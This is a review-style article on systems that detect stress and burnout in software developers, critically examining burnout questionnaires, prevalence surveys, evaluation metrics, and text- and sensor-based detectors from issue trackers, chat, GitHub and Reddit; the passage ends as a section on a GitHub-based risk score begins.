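# Detecting Stress and Burnout in Software Developers: How the Systems Work, Whether Early Warning Helps, and the Risks of Being Monitored

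## What burnout is, how it is measured, and what a detector has to predict

Burnout detection uses data about people at work to try to identify who has burnout or is developing it. Software developers are convenient to study because they report faults and argue about fixes in writing, comment line by line on each other's code, and save their changes to servers that log the time of each one. Researchers have also put wristbands on developers and office workers, recorded how they type, and asked them to fill in questionnaires. A program turns these data into a score, and the worker, a manager or a research team decides what to do about it. How useful the score is depends first on what burnout is and how to tell whether a particular person has it.

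Definitions of burnout usually start from its entry in ICD-11, the current edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. According to the WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019), burnout is a syndrome "resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". It has three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a reduced sense of being effective at work. The WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition, and lists it in a chapter on reasons other than illness for contacting health services. Writers on software engineering sometimes miss this. Ribeiro (2025), for example, states in *Understanding the relationships between the perceptions of burnout and instability* that the WHO made burnout an occupational disease. Without an internationally agreed diagnosis, there is no obvious standard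 against which to check a detector.

Stress is a shorter-term reaction to demands. It can rise in the hours before a software release and pass by the evening, and it need not lead to burnout. Burnout builds up over months and does not lift quickly, according to *BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026), which proposes a way to score burnout risk from public coding activity. Depression is a medical condition that can affect every part of life, whereas the WHO ties burnout to work. This distinction is harder to make in a clinic because the symptoms of burnout often overlap with those of other illnesses, as *BurnoutWords* (Nath and Kurpicz-Briki, 2021) notes. Burnout also differs from a bad mood. Sanko and colleagues observe that a developer can be exhausted and disengaged while writing civil comments, and people who like their jobs are surely rude at times too.

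Job demands-resources theory, a common account of what causes burnout, sorts the features of a job into demands (workload, deadlines, conflicting roles) and resources (such as a supportive supervisor). In this theory, excessive demands lead to exhaustion and missing resources lead to disengagement, as Garcia Colato, Samtani and Macy (2026) summarize it in *Occupational burnout in information technology workers*. Sanko and colleagues apply the theory to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use. Users can make unlimited requests of the volunteers who maintain such a project without losing anything themselves, and no manager can pass the work to someone else. Nearly all detectors score the person, which fits slightly awkwardly with a theory that places the causes of burnout in the job.

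### The questionnaires

Researchers measure burnout mainly with self-report questionnaires, most often the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI). *Maladaptive personality traits are associated with burnout risk in Italian anesthesiologists* describes its best-known version, which is for people who care for others and has 22 statements. Nine cover emotional exhaustion ("I feel emotionally drained from my work"), five cover depersonalisation (a cold and impersonal attitude to other people), and eight cover personal accomplishment. Respondents rate each statement from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). Each dimension is scored separately, with maximum scores of 54, 30 and 48. High scores for exhaustion and depersonalisation combined with a low score for accomplishment count as burnout. A general version for occupations without patients has 16 statements and measures cynicism instead of depersonalisation.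 Ribeiro gave this version to 411 Brazilian software professionals.

Studies differ in how they turn the three sums into a yes or no. In the study of Italian anaesthesiologists, depersonalisation is high above 12 points. In *Prevalence and factors associated with burnout among frontline primary health care providers*, a review of studies from poorer countries, it is high from 10, so a doctor with 11 points would score high there but not in the Italian study. The choice of rule can matter even more than the choice of limit. *Burnout in intensive care units* surveyed 300 hospital professionals and found high exhaustion in 33% of them, a "high level of burnout" in 31%, and people "in burnout" in 9%. *Assessment of Mental Health in Healthcare Personnel*, a review of such scales, lists among the criticisms of the MBI that it has no universally accepted limits and that users have to pay for a licence.

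The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory (OLBI) is free, which partly explains its appeal to people who build software. It measures exhaustion and disengagement and omits the third dimension, which some researchers consider inessential to the syndrome. The score is the mean of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 4. It has no agreed cutoff either. *Using Natural Language Processing to find Indication for Burnout with Text Classification* (2024) lists three in use: at least 2.25 for exhaustion and 2.1 for disengagement; at least 3.13 and 2.72, for severe burnout in clinical samples; or a total of 35 points out of 64. A developer who scores 19 points on the eight exhaustion questions and 17 on the eight disengagement questions has means of 2.38 and 2.13 and a total of 36. This person has burnout by the first rule, is well below the thresholds of the second, and is at increased risk by the third.

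Other questionnaires define burnout differently. *The Connection Between Burnout and Personality Types in Software Developers* (2019) uses the SMBM, which begins with items on fatigue, such as feeling tired, having no energy for work in the morning and feeling physically drained. The Burnout Assessment Tool, which Garcia Colato and colleagues used, also covers trouble concentrating and controlling one's emotions. Industry surveys are often far shorter. *Survey Questions*, from DORA, a research programme on software team performance, has four items on burnout over the last three months: feeling burned out, feeling indifferent or cynical, feeling ineffective, and having feelings about work that spoil life outside it.

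### Where "over 80% of developers" comes from

Papers and articles on burnout in software developers often begin with a very high estimate of how common it is. In *Machine Learning Models for the Early Detection of Burnout in Software Engineering*, Tulili, Rastogi and Capiluppi (2026) write that "a staggering 82%" of surveyed developers suffered from burnout. They cite two 2021 surveys, neither of which used a validated questionnaire.

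The better-known of the two produced a figure of 83%. Haystack Analytics (2021) announced it in a press release, and the polling firm Survation did the fieldwork that June. Haystack sells a product that reads a team's coding data and, by its own description, helps to prevent developer burnout. The pollsters interviewed just over 250 people in the UK, according to the press report *83% of UK software engineers suffer burnout, COVID-19 made it worse* (2021). Only 26% of them were purely developers. The rest worked wholly or partly in operations, the job of keeping systems running.

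The main weakness of the 83% figure is that it counts everyone who reported burnout to any degree. According to DevStyler, 55% described their burnout as moderate or severe and 17% reported none, which leaves 28% with something milder. Sample size is a smaller problem, because a figure like this from 250 people drawn at random would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Junade Ali, who led the survey and mentors engineering managers at Haystack, described it in Computer Weekly's *How to prevent developer burnout* as "representative opinion polling". It may well be representative, but the answers are opinions, since respondents had to judge for themselves what burnout meant, in the second summer of a pandemic.

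The 82% figure comes from a blog. Umer (2021), in *Burnout in Software Development*, asked 504 developers and managers, most of them in the United States, whether they were experiencing burnout or had experienced it in the last six to eight months. Almost half reported it to a "great" or "moderate" extent. Umer does not say how the participants were recruited, and a survey about burnout is likely to attract people who have something to say about it.

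Figures like these do not seem to measure one thing. ITPro's *Burnout is now rife across the software community* sets Haystack's 83% next to a 2023 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which 73% of developers had experienced burnout at some point in their career. If both surveys had measured the same condition in the same kind of population, the share for a whole career should be at least as high as the share for one month in 2021.

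Validated questionnaires give rates well below four in five. Garcia Colato and colleagues analysed answers from 292 information technology professionals in the United States, a broader group than developers, who had completed the Burnout Assessment Tool in 2023. Overall, 85 of them (29%) were at high risk, including 42 (14%) whose scores indicated severe burnout. On the single dimension of mental distance, however, 51% were above the cutoff. The same dataset can therefore give a rate of 14%, 29% or 51%, depending on the measure used. Ribeiro cites older studies of software workers with similar results. In one, at least 39% had a high score on at least one dimension, and in another, 43% had a high score on cynicism. Both Ribeiro and Garcia Colato and colleagues recruited volunteers, largely online, so even these results are not firm estimates for the profession.

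### How a detector is built and scored

A detector starts from input such as a year of a developer's comments or a week of pulse readings. The builders reduce this to features, which are numbers a program can compare, such as the share of messages sent after ten at night, the average pulse, or the frequency of negative words. They also need a label for each example, which is the answer the program should learn to give. Then they fit a model, a formula whose weights they adjust until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Finally, they run it on examples not used in the fitting and count the mistakes.

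The labels used to train a burnout detector deserve more suspicion than the model, because the model learns to reproduce them. If the labels are scores on the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory (OLBI), the model learns to predict those scores. If they come from students who read comments and marked the angry ones, the model learns to predict which comments students would mark as angry, even if it is called a burnout detector.

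Suppose a model goes through 100 developers, of whom 20 have burnout according to a questionnaire. It flags 25 people, and 15 of those are among the 20. Precision, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall, the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

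The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a good F1 by flagging everybody. Accuracy, the share of all 100 people whom the model classifies correctly, is much higher here, at 0.85. But a useless model that flagged nobody would still have an accuracy of 0.80. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide when the condition is uncommon.

Unlike all these numbers, the AUC does not depend on where the builders set the limit for a flag. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one affected and one unaffected developer, in which the affected developer has the higher score. The 20 affected developers and the 80 others form 1,600 pairs. If the affected developer scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

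A weak system can look strong if the test examples are not really new. Say ten people wear a wristband for two weeks and the researchers cut the recordings into thousands of five-minute stretches. If they pick the test stretches at random, every wearer is in both the training data and the test data. Suppose one wearer has a fast pulse and reports a lot of stress. The model can score well by linking that person's pulse to frequent stress, without learning anything about stress itself. Neighbouring stretches are also nearly identical, so the model may be tested on data much like what it was trained on. Both advantages disappear when the system is used on someone new. Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the data by person. They train the model on nine people, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each person has been used for testing.

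The risk that a model merely recognises people is even greater for burnout than for stress. Stress changes within a day, so such a model will still get many moments wrong. Burnout hardly changes in two weeks, so every stretch of data from one wearer has the same label, and a model can score perfectly just by recognising the wearer. Sanko and colleagues did hold people out. They refitted their model ten times, each time without one of the ten developers who had publicly disclosed burnout, and seven of the ten still scored higher than 80% of the comparison group.

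Testing a model on the same people it was trained on makes sense for a device that its owner first calibrates for a month, because the device only has to work on that owner's later data. Tulili and colleagues seem to be thinking of such cases when they call accuracy a reasonable measure where the same subjects appear in training and test data. But the result doesn't show how well a model would work for a company that wants to score new employees. Their review pools results by type of model, without separating tests on the same people from tests on new people.

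### What the published systems detect

That review is the broadest survey of the field so far. Tulili and colleagues searched for studies from 2000 to 2025 that used machine learning to detect burnout, or something close to it, in software developers and other IT professionals. They included 64 studies and sorted them into six categories. Forty-four studies detect emotion and stress, 11 detect toxic or uncivil messages, and three sort developers' messages by positive or negative tone. Another three predict who will resign or go inactive, one relates the emotional tone of written reports to burnout and productivity, and two aim to predict burnout itself.

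Those two studies are small. Nath and Kurpicz-Briki trained a support vector machine, a model that fits the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, on text from interviews with burnout patients, not on anything developers had written at work. They collected 216 extracts, and the model classified about 80% of them correctly. According to Tulili and colleagues, the other study built a wearable device that estimates a burnout level from heart rate and blood oxygen. Dovleac and colleagues trained it on 30 people over a month, with a psychologist overseeing the work, and tested it on five.

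Someone might object that the search itself produced this imbalance, since Tulili and colleagues deliberately included the words "stress", "emotion" and "sentiment" when their first query, on burnout alone, missed papers they considered relevant. That does explain why there are so many emotion studies. It doesn't explain why there are so few on burnout, because the wider query would have caught those as well. (It would not have caught everything: the reviewers accepted only peer-reviewed work from a short list of publishers, and *BurnRiSc* appeared later.)

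Text is the most common input, used in 41 studies. Body sensors, mostly for heart activity and skin conductance, appear in 23, and 13 used movement data, which includes typing, mouse use and step counts. Eight used facial expressions and two used voice. The numbers add up to more than 64 because 16 studies combined several inputs.

Models that detect emotion or stress perform better with text than with sensor data. Tulili and colleagues grouped these models into families and took the median result of each. For text, seven of the ten families had a median F1 above 0.625, and the best, support vector machines and their relatives, reached about 0.7. For sensor and movement data, every family had a median F1 below 0.625, although most had a median accuracy above 0.75. High accuracy with a low F1 is expected when one answer is much more common than the other in the data. Tulili and colleagues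 also suspect noisy recordings and measurements on mismatched scales.

These medians are taken over model variants, not studies, with about a thousand variants for text and slightly more for sensors, so a team that tried 200 settings counts far more than a team that tried two. The results for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, also look inconsistent. Their median precision and median recall on text are both around 0.94, which is why the review recommends them, yet they are not among the seven families with a median F1 above 0.625. A model's F1 score always lies between its precision and its recall, so the most likely explanation is that the medians describe different sets of models, because not every study reported every measure. The text and sensor models were also mostly built for different tasks, such as finding anger in a written comment or estimating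 how agitated someone is from skin measurements, so the gap in scores is not evidence that text reveals burnout better.

Tulili and colleagues treat this work as burnout research because recurring frustration and anger can lead to emotional exhaustion, and prolonged stress raises the risk of burnout. A system that detects these feelings early might therefore give a warning in time. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would mean following developers for months, giving them a validated questionnaire, and checking whether the detected emotions predict their answers. Tulili and colleagues conclude in their review that the field relies mainly on proxies, or measurable stand-ins for burnout, and describe "a gap between machine learning practices and validated burnout measurement".

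Many systems estimate arousal, meaning how activated or calm a person seems, but researchers disagree on whether high or low arousal is the warning sign. Tulili and colleagues name high arousal as a warning sign of burnout, while Sanko and colleagues count low arousal in a developer's writing as a sign of exhaustion. Both views have support in earlier research, and both may be right, at different stages or for different people. But a detector's builders have to choose one, and they still wouldn't know which to choose even if their model recognised arousal perfectly.

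Toxicity detectors classify messages, but a hostile message may wear down the person who receives it rather than the person who wrote it. Resignation is also a doubtful stand-in for burnout, since people leave jobs for better pay or a better manager. In Umer's survey, 78% of the developers planned to change jobs within a year, and only 22% gave burnout as the reason. When burnout does lead someone to resign, the resignation comes at the end of the process, which is late for an early warning.

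## Reading emotion and burnout in written text: issue trackers, code review and Reddit

Much of what developers write at work goes into issue trackers, where users report faults or request features and developers discuss what to do about them. In *Mining Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues (2016) looked for signs of burnout in 700,000 reports and more than two million comments from about 1,000 open-source Apache Foundation projects, all of which use a tracker called Jira. The title names three scales for describing an emotion. Valence is how pleasant it is, arousal is how activated the person is, and dominance is how much in control the person feels. Mäntylä and colleagues expected people at risk of burnout to write with low valence, low dominance and high arousal, and productive people to score high on all three.

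### How a comment gets its score

The scores are based on a word list that Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) published in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*. 1,865 people rated words on scales from 1 to 9, and the list gives each word's average ratings. For example, "joy" has a valence of 8.21 and "sadness" has a valence of 2.40. Sanko and colleagues cite the same list in their work on scoring GitHub activity.

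A program splits a comment into words and ignores any that are not on the list, which removes most pasted code and error logs. On each scale, it then keeps only the highest-rated and lowest-rated words. If all the comment's ratings are above the list's overall average, the program uses that average as the lowest rating, or as the highest if they are all below it.

Suppose a developer writes "No joy with the new parser, only sadness", and only "joy" and "sadness" are on the list.

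| Scale | "joy" | "sadness" | Difference | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 8.21 | 2.40 | 5.81 | 5.31 |
| Arousal | 5.55 | 2.81 | 2.74 | 4.18 |
| Dominance | 7.00 | 3.84 | 3.16 | 5.42 |

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the lower rating from the higher one, so the comment has a valence score of 5.81. This difference measures how extreme or mixed the words are, yet Mäntylä and colleagues interpret a higher score as a more pleasant comment. If the list's average valence is about 5, a comment whose only listed word is "joy" scores 3.21, and one whose only listed word is "sadness" scores a similar 2.60. A follow-up paper, *Bootstrapping a Lexicon for Emotional Arousal in Software Engineering* (Mäntylä, Novielli and colleagues, 2017), instead describes the score as the sum of the two extremes.

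The team probably computed a third version, half the sum, which is the midpoint in the last column. The published average valence of issue titles was between 5.5 and 6.0, and the midpoint gives numbers of that size. A sum would usually come to 10 or more. For a difference to be that large, the typical title would need two words about as far apart as "joy" and "sadness", which is hard to believe of a short line about a software fault. Comparisons between groups of issues come out the same with the sum and the midpoint, so the findings below make sense on either reading.

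The invented comment also shows a weakness that Mäntylä and colleagues acknowledge. The program counted "joy" even though the developer wrote "no joy". It also ignores intensifiers such as "really", because the list has no ratings for how much they add.

### What the scores picked up in Jira

Comments on more urgent issues scored higher for arousal. Across all comments, the average was 3.74 for issues with the priority "Trivial" and 3.98 for "Blocker", the label for showstopping faults. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Mäntylä and colleagues found no consistent difference between "Critical" and "Blocker", the two highest priorities.

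Valence was lowest for bugs, whose titles averaged 5.49, compared with 5.87 for ordinary tasks and 5.96 for new features and improvements. Valence rose as people worked on an issue. In 124,537 closed issues with at least four comments, the last comment was more pleasant than the first (d = 0.37) and showed more control (d = 0.28), while arousal hardly changed. Valence rose much more for the person who had reported the problem (0.37) than for the developer assigned to fix it (0.11). Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that the reporter receives the fix like a gift, whereas the developer has had to do the work.

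The team had also expected developers who felt in control to resolve issues faster, but dominance was nearly the same in fast and slow issues and, if anything, slightly higher in the slow ones. Valence was more closely related to resolution time. More pleasant comments went with quicker fixes, although the team points out that a bug that remains after several attempted repairs will also make people write less pleasantly. For about 60,000 issues from 14 projects, the team fitted models to separate the slower half from the faster half. With ordinary data such as priority and the number of comments, the AUC was 0.747. Adding older measures of sentiment, emotion and politeness raised it to 0.759, and adding the three scales raised it to 0.782.

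Mäntylä and colleagues count it in the method's favour that most of these results match common sense, but that may be because the scores largely describe the issue rather than the person writing about it. Anyone reporting a bug needs words like "error", "fail" or "crash", which presumably have low valence however cheerful the writer is, and the last comment on a closed issue is often some form of "thanks".

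Mäntylä and colleagues did not measure burnout itself, and they acknowledge that they had no questionnaire scores or reports from developers about how they felt. They report that their burnout pattern tends to appear with high-priority bugs that take long to resolve and have many watchers and comments. These are plausible sources of strain, but the team analysed issues and did not follow any developer from one issue to the next.

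### Words that mean something else in software

Sentiment tools trained on film reviews or social media count words such as "kill", "execute" and "abort" as negative, but developers usually write about killing processes, executing commands and aborting builds without any negative feeling. Words can also be scored too positively. "Free" has a high valence on the general list, but Mäntylä and colleagues found a Jira user who was reporting a problem, being "unable to free up the memory".

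One remedy is a word list made for software text. To build their 2017 arousal lexicon, Mäntylä and colleagues started with words that seemed likely to express calm or agitation. They then trained a word-embedding model, which represents each word by the words that appear around it, on the Jira reports. They used the model to find words that developers use in similar ways, such as "soon" and "asap". They dropped many words about speed because in Jira these usually describe how fast a program runs, not how rushed the writer feels. Two members of the team rated the remaining 428 words from calm to excited.

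Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32, and for 14% of the words one rater chose the calm side of the scale and the other the excited side. People who know software well apparently find it hard to judge how much agitation a single word conveys. Even so, adding the new list to the general one raised the difference in arousal scores between "Blocker" and "Trivial" comments from 0.35 to 0.51. The combined list therefore separates priorities better, but it is better at detecting arousal only if people who work on urgent issues are more agitated, an assumption the team took from psychology and did not test. Islam and Zibran (2018), in *DEVA*, built a dictionary tool that detects both valence and arousal. On 1,795 labelled Jira comments, its precision was above 82% and its recall above 78%.

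The other remedy is fine-tuning, in which researchers take a language model already trained on a large amount of general text and continue training it on labelled comments by developers. The model processes each word together with its neighbours, so it can learn that "kill" is harmless before "process", and it may handle "no joy" correctly. This is one reason to expect transformers, which Tulili and colleagues recommend in their review, to do better than word lists. However, a fine-tuned model still depends on its labels. *Individual Differences Limit Predicting Well-being and Productivity Using Software Repositories* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2021) also cites earlier comparisons in which neither general tools nor those made for software text agreed with human labels or with each other.

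### Chat messages against developers' own reports

Kuutila and colleagues asked developers how they felt, which the Jira study had not done. For eight months in 2017 and early 2018, one project team at a Finnish software company received a short questionnaire at eight every morning. Among other things, it asked how often they had felt stressed since their last answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eight developers gave 497 usable answers. The researchers matched each answer with data from the previous working day: how much code the person had changed, how many chat messages they had sent, which emojis they had used, and how pleasant and how agitated their words were, according to lexicons translated into Finnish. The researchers also recorded customer meetings and failed tests.

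The chat and code data together explained about 2% of the variation in stress. A model using only the respondent's identity, the weekday and the date explained 39%, and adding the chat and code data left this at 39%. No measure based on words or emojis significantly predicted stress. Only the amount of code changed did, with more code changed on one day associated with more stress the next morning.

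Kuutila and colleagues conclude that such systems need a separate model for each developer, because the same behaviour can mean different things. One developer felt less hurried after a productive day, although across the whole team productive days were associated with more hurry. Individual models explained up to 26% of the variation in hurry. For stress, the method produced a model for only two of the four developers they tried, and these explained 10% and 9% of the variation. This is weak evidence, because each model had ten predictors, and ten columns of random numbers fitted to 100 answers would also explain about 10% on average. The researchers did not test the models on later days, which would have shown whether the patterns were real.

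The study is a limited test of stress detection. It covers one small team, and the two developers whom Kuutila and colleagues interviewed said that the project had little time pressure and that the chat was almost entirely about technical matters. A team in serious trouble might have shown clearer signs of stress. But plenty of teams use their chat mostly for technical matters, and a company that scored those messages would learn very little about who was stressed.

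### Hostile messages as a cause of stress

Text can also contain the causes of stress, which may be easier to find than its symptoms. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects often complain about the tone of the requests they receive. *Stress and Burnout in Open Source* (Raman, Cao and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example. A user of the web framework Angular complained that he had waited two years for a feature that still did not work. A contributor asked what kind of attitude that was and pointed out that the user had had two years to write it himself.

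Raman and colleagues built a classifier for toxic comments on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Such comments are rare, so they searched discussions that maintainers had locked as "too heated" and replies containing the word "attitude". They labelled the resulting 386 discussions by hand and found at least one toxic comment in 167 of them. They kept half of the discussions for testing and trained the classifier on the other half plus 225 ordinary discussions. The classifier is a support vector machine, and its best version used the outputs of two existing tools, a politeness detector and Google's Perspective, which scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is.

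To stop technical uses of words like "kill" and "abort" from being mistaken for hostility, the researchers compared 10,000 GitHub issues with general English and listed the words that are much more common on GitHub. When the classifier flags a comment, the program replaces these words with a neutral filler and classifies the comment again. If only the jargon had made the comment look hostile, the program removes the flag.

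In cross-validation, the classifier had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.42. On the discussions kept for testing, precision was 0.75 and recall 0.35, so it missed about two thirds of the toxic ones. Raman and colleagues then ran it on 100,000 randomly chosen issues and read 100 of those it had flagged. Only half were toxic. Precision is expected to fall when toxic discussions are rarer. In the labelled data, 43% of discussions contained a toxic comment, whereas the team found none in a random sample of 300. A precision of 50% may be tolerable for studying trends, provided the errors do not change over time, but it is less tolerable in a moderation tool, where half the warnings would go to people who had done nothing wrong.

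The classifier flagged about 6 in every 1,000 issues between 2012 and 2018, and the rate fell over the period. The rate was also lower in projects with many company employees than in popular projects without company backing. Raman and colleagues suspect that growing awareness reduced toxic behaviour and also made people talk about it more. They did not measure stress or burnout, so nobody can tell from these data whether maintainers were better off in 2018.

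Later work has tried to describe the kinds of toxicity particular to developers. For *Did You Miss My Comment or What?*, Miller, Cohen and colleagues collected and closely read 100 toxic GitHub discussions, since toxicity takes different forms on different platforms. *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications*, a 2024 paper on issue comments and code reviews, reports that entitlement and arrogance are more common on GitHub than on Reddit or Twitter, and that off-the-shelf detectors are ineffective on GitHub. Its classifier, which uses word lists from psychology and a theory of moral values, improved on an existing detector for software text by up to 7% in F1.

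As an early warning, toxicity detection has an advantage over reading a developer's mood because it can reveal a problem in the working conditions that a project can change, for instance by blocking a user or sharing out the replies. A sensible version would count the hostile messages each maintainer receives and check, with a questionnaire some months later, whether those who received more were more exhausted. Raman and colleagues have a similar long-term aim, but their study covers only finding the messages.

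### Burnout posts on Reddit

A more direct approach is to train a model on texts in which people describe their own burnout. Mascha Kurpicz-Briki's team at Bern University of Applied Sciences had earlier worked with interviews of burnout patients, and turned to the discussion site Reddit to find more texts. In *BurnoutEnsemble*, Merhbene, Nath and colleagues (2022) searched the site for "burnout" and its variants and found 1,536 posts. Many were about tyres or about being tired of a video game. The team removed these, collected the replies to the remaining posts, and picked out by hand 352 texts in which someone described burnout from work or study in the first person.

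For comparison, they took 13,216 posts from other Reddit forums, including ones on science, jokes, parenting, personal finance and technical support. With the burnout posts, this made 13,568 samples, of which 2.6% were about burnout. The model's input for each post was a count of each of the 500 most common words.

Because there were so few burnout posts, a single model trained on everything missed half of them. The team therefore trained a group of models, each on the same 246 burnout posts and a different set of 246 comparison posts. In one version of the group, each set came from a single forum. A new post counted as burnout if enough of the models classified it that way.

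On a test set of 4,071 posts, 106 of them about burnout, the version with single-forum batches reached a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.43 when it required 85% of the votes. These figures imply a precision of about 0.28. The system found about 99 of the 106 burnout posts and wrongly flagged about 250 others. The team compared several voting thresholds on this same test set, so the results may be slightly too high. A press release from the university, *Show me your posts, and I'll tell you if you're burned out* (2022), reported that the method "successfully identified 93% of burnout cases", which were posts rather than people, and did not mention the false alarms.

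Merhbene and colleagues defend the preference for recall by imagining a clinician who reviews every flagged case, and for whom missing a patient is worse than reading a few extra texts. That seems right for a clinic, but the balance would be quite different in a company, where a flag might reach a manager.

### Burnout or the topic of the forum?

A model that counts words could do well here without detecting burnout itself, because people with burnout write about jobs, bosses and being tired, and people in a forum for jokes mostly do not. The team also required the burnout posts, but not the general comparison posts, to be in the first person, so frequent use of "I" and "my" might help separate the two groups.

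Merhbene and colleagues ran two checks on whether their model relied on easy clues. First, they deleted "burnout" and its variants from the burnout posts. On a balanced test set, the accuracy of their logistic regression model, which weighs word counts to give a probability, fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. The model therefore did not depend heavily on those words, though it could still use other words about work and fatigue. Second, they replaced the general posts with first-person posts from a depression forum. Accuracy was 0.84, so the model can do more than separate distress from small talk. Topic was still an easy clue, however, because burnout posts deal with work or study and depression posts need not.

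They also read the false alarms and found that many were about work, stress, depression or anxiety. They take this as a sign that the model had identified features related to burnout, and suggest that some of these writers may really have had it. Some may have, but a model that only detected the topic of a post would be expected to produce the same kind of false alarms. Separating the two explanations requires comparing people who write about the same thing, such as their working day, but differ in whether they have burnout.

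The team later ran a very similar test in *Using Natural Language Processing to find Indication for Burnout with Text Classification*. They asked adults in German-speaking Switzerland to complete the OLBI and describe how they felt on getting up, at lunch, before going to bed and over the last weekend. Only 17 people finished the survey, which gave 66 usable answers. The team labelled each answer by its writer's OLBI score, once under each of the three cutoff rules. Depending on the rule, four, two or seven of the 17 people counted as having burnout.

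The Reddit model works only in English, so the team fine-tuned GermanBERT, a German language model, on four sets of training data. The first consisted of testimonials from articles, blogs, videos, interviews and a book, 387 by people with burnout and 310 by others. For the second, a native speaker turned lists of symptoms from the clinical literature into 508 phrases, such as "emotional exhaustion", and wrote an opposite for each. For the third, the team used GPT-3.5 to help expand these phrases into almost 4,000 sentences. The fourth combined those sentences with the testimonials. The table gives the models' F1 scores on the survey answers. Its last row, calculated from the number of people above each cutoff, shows what a program would score by flagging every answer.

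| Training data | First cutoff (4 of 17 people) | Second cutoff (2 of 17) | Third cutoff (7 of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online testimonials | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Symptom phrases | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Generated sentences | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Generated sentences and testimonials | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

The first model had an F1 of about 0.85 on testimonials held back from training, but on the survey it did worse than flagging everybody, whichever cutoff the team used. The combined model was clearly better, but under the third cutoff it still did worse than flagging everybody. None of these numbers is stable. Under the second cutoff, for example, all the positive examples came from two people.

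The online data and the survey differed in several ways. The people who wrote the testimonials had chosen to write about burnout and usually knew that they had it. The survey participants answered questions about an ordinary day, and some barely mentioned work. The label's meaning also changed, from "this text is about burnout" to "the person who wrote this text has a high score". A contented paragraph about a weekend therefore counts as a burnout text if its writer scored above the cutoff, and no model could be expected to recognise it as one.

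The team discussed some of the answers with mental health experts. One participant, who had burnout by two of the three rules, wrote of often being exhausted from the day but more or less satisfied. The model classified this answer as showing no burnout, and every expert agreed because the text did not connect the exhaustion with work. Another participant, who scored below all the cutoffs, described feeling lonely while a partner was away. The model flagged this answer, and none of the experts agreed. The team recommends collecting several texts from each person over time, which makes sense because a short text may contain little information and burnout develops slowly.

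The German model probably learned to recognise burnout stories, since it relied on accounts that people volunteered and failed when writers were answering questions about their day. The Reddit model also relied on volunteered accounts and may well have learned the same thing, although the two models differed in language, type and training texts. Until someone tests the Reddit model on texts paired with questionnaire scores, its 93% is little evidence that it can find burnout in people who have not mentioned it.

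### Language models as readers

A large language model can follow written instructions, so researchers no longer need thousands of labelled examples to look for burnout in text. In *Cyber Exodus*, Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied one to 354,861 posts written between 2018 and April 2026 in five Reddit communities for security staff and system administrators. About three quarters of the posts came from the forum for system administrators, so the people posting are more often colleagues of developers than developers.

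The team first needed to find the posts that expressed some distress about work. They labelled 410 posts by hand and tested three methods on 82 of them. The language model Kimi K2.5, given a few examples, classified 87.8% correctly. A support vector machine using word frequencies reached 84.2%, a difference of three posts, and Kimi without examples reached 82.9%. The team chose the support vector machine, which is far cheaper to run on a whole archive, and it selected 144,652 posts.

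Kimi then checked each of these for four symptoms from the Burnout Assessment Tool: exhaustion, mental distance from work, trouble controlling emotions, and trouble with memory, attention or decisions. It had to supply the supporting passage for every symptom it reported. It found at least one symptom in 12,237 posts, or 3.4% of the collection.

Two trained people labelled 100 posts to check the results. The model's F1 was 0.98 for detecting any symptom, 0.84 for exhaustion, 0.83 for mental distance, 0.81 for emotional trouble and 0.52 for cognitive trouble. These are good results for a model given only instructions, but they come from the easier posts, because the team scored the model only where the two labellers agreed. The two labellers disagreed about mental distance on 24 of the 100 posts.

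The F1 of 0.98 comes from only 95 posts, 81% of which had a symptom, so labelling every post as having one would have scored about 0.90. Only about 18 posts had no symptom, too few for a good estimate of how often the model raises a false alarm. If the model wrongly flagged just 5% of the symptom-free posts it received from the full collection, false alarms would make up roughly half of the 12,237.

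With that reservation, the separate symptoms were informative. Exhaustion appeared in almost every complaint about staffing or workload, while mental distance appeared alongside disillusionment with the work itself and a clash of values. Among posts with only one symptom, those with mental distance mentioned plans or thoughts of leaving about twice as often as the others, a difference that a single burnout score would have hidden. But some of the link between mental distance and leaving may come from the wording, because the same language model labelled both, and a sentence such as "I'm done caring about this job" could count towards both.

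Mehjabin and colleagues chose forum posts partly because people in security work are reluctant to admit to burnout at work. In one survey they cite, 60% of respondents said they were unlikely to report stress or burnout to management. Forum users may be franker, but the researchers had no questionnaire scores for them, so they could only check whether the model agreed with other readers. They claim to find symptoms in a piece of writing, not to diagnose its author, and they cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on social media did poorly on patients with confirmed diagnoses.

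## A burnout risk score computed from public GitHub activity

Sanko and colleagues built BurnRiSc to find people who would not write about burnout on a forum, because they have not noticed that anything is wrong or because they keep it to themselves. It computes a burnout risk score between 0 and 1 for each month of a person's time on a project, using GitHub's records of work on public projects: commits (saved changes to the code), pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project), code reviews, and comments on reviews and issues.

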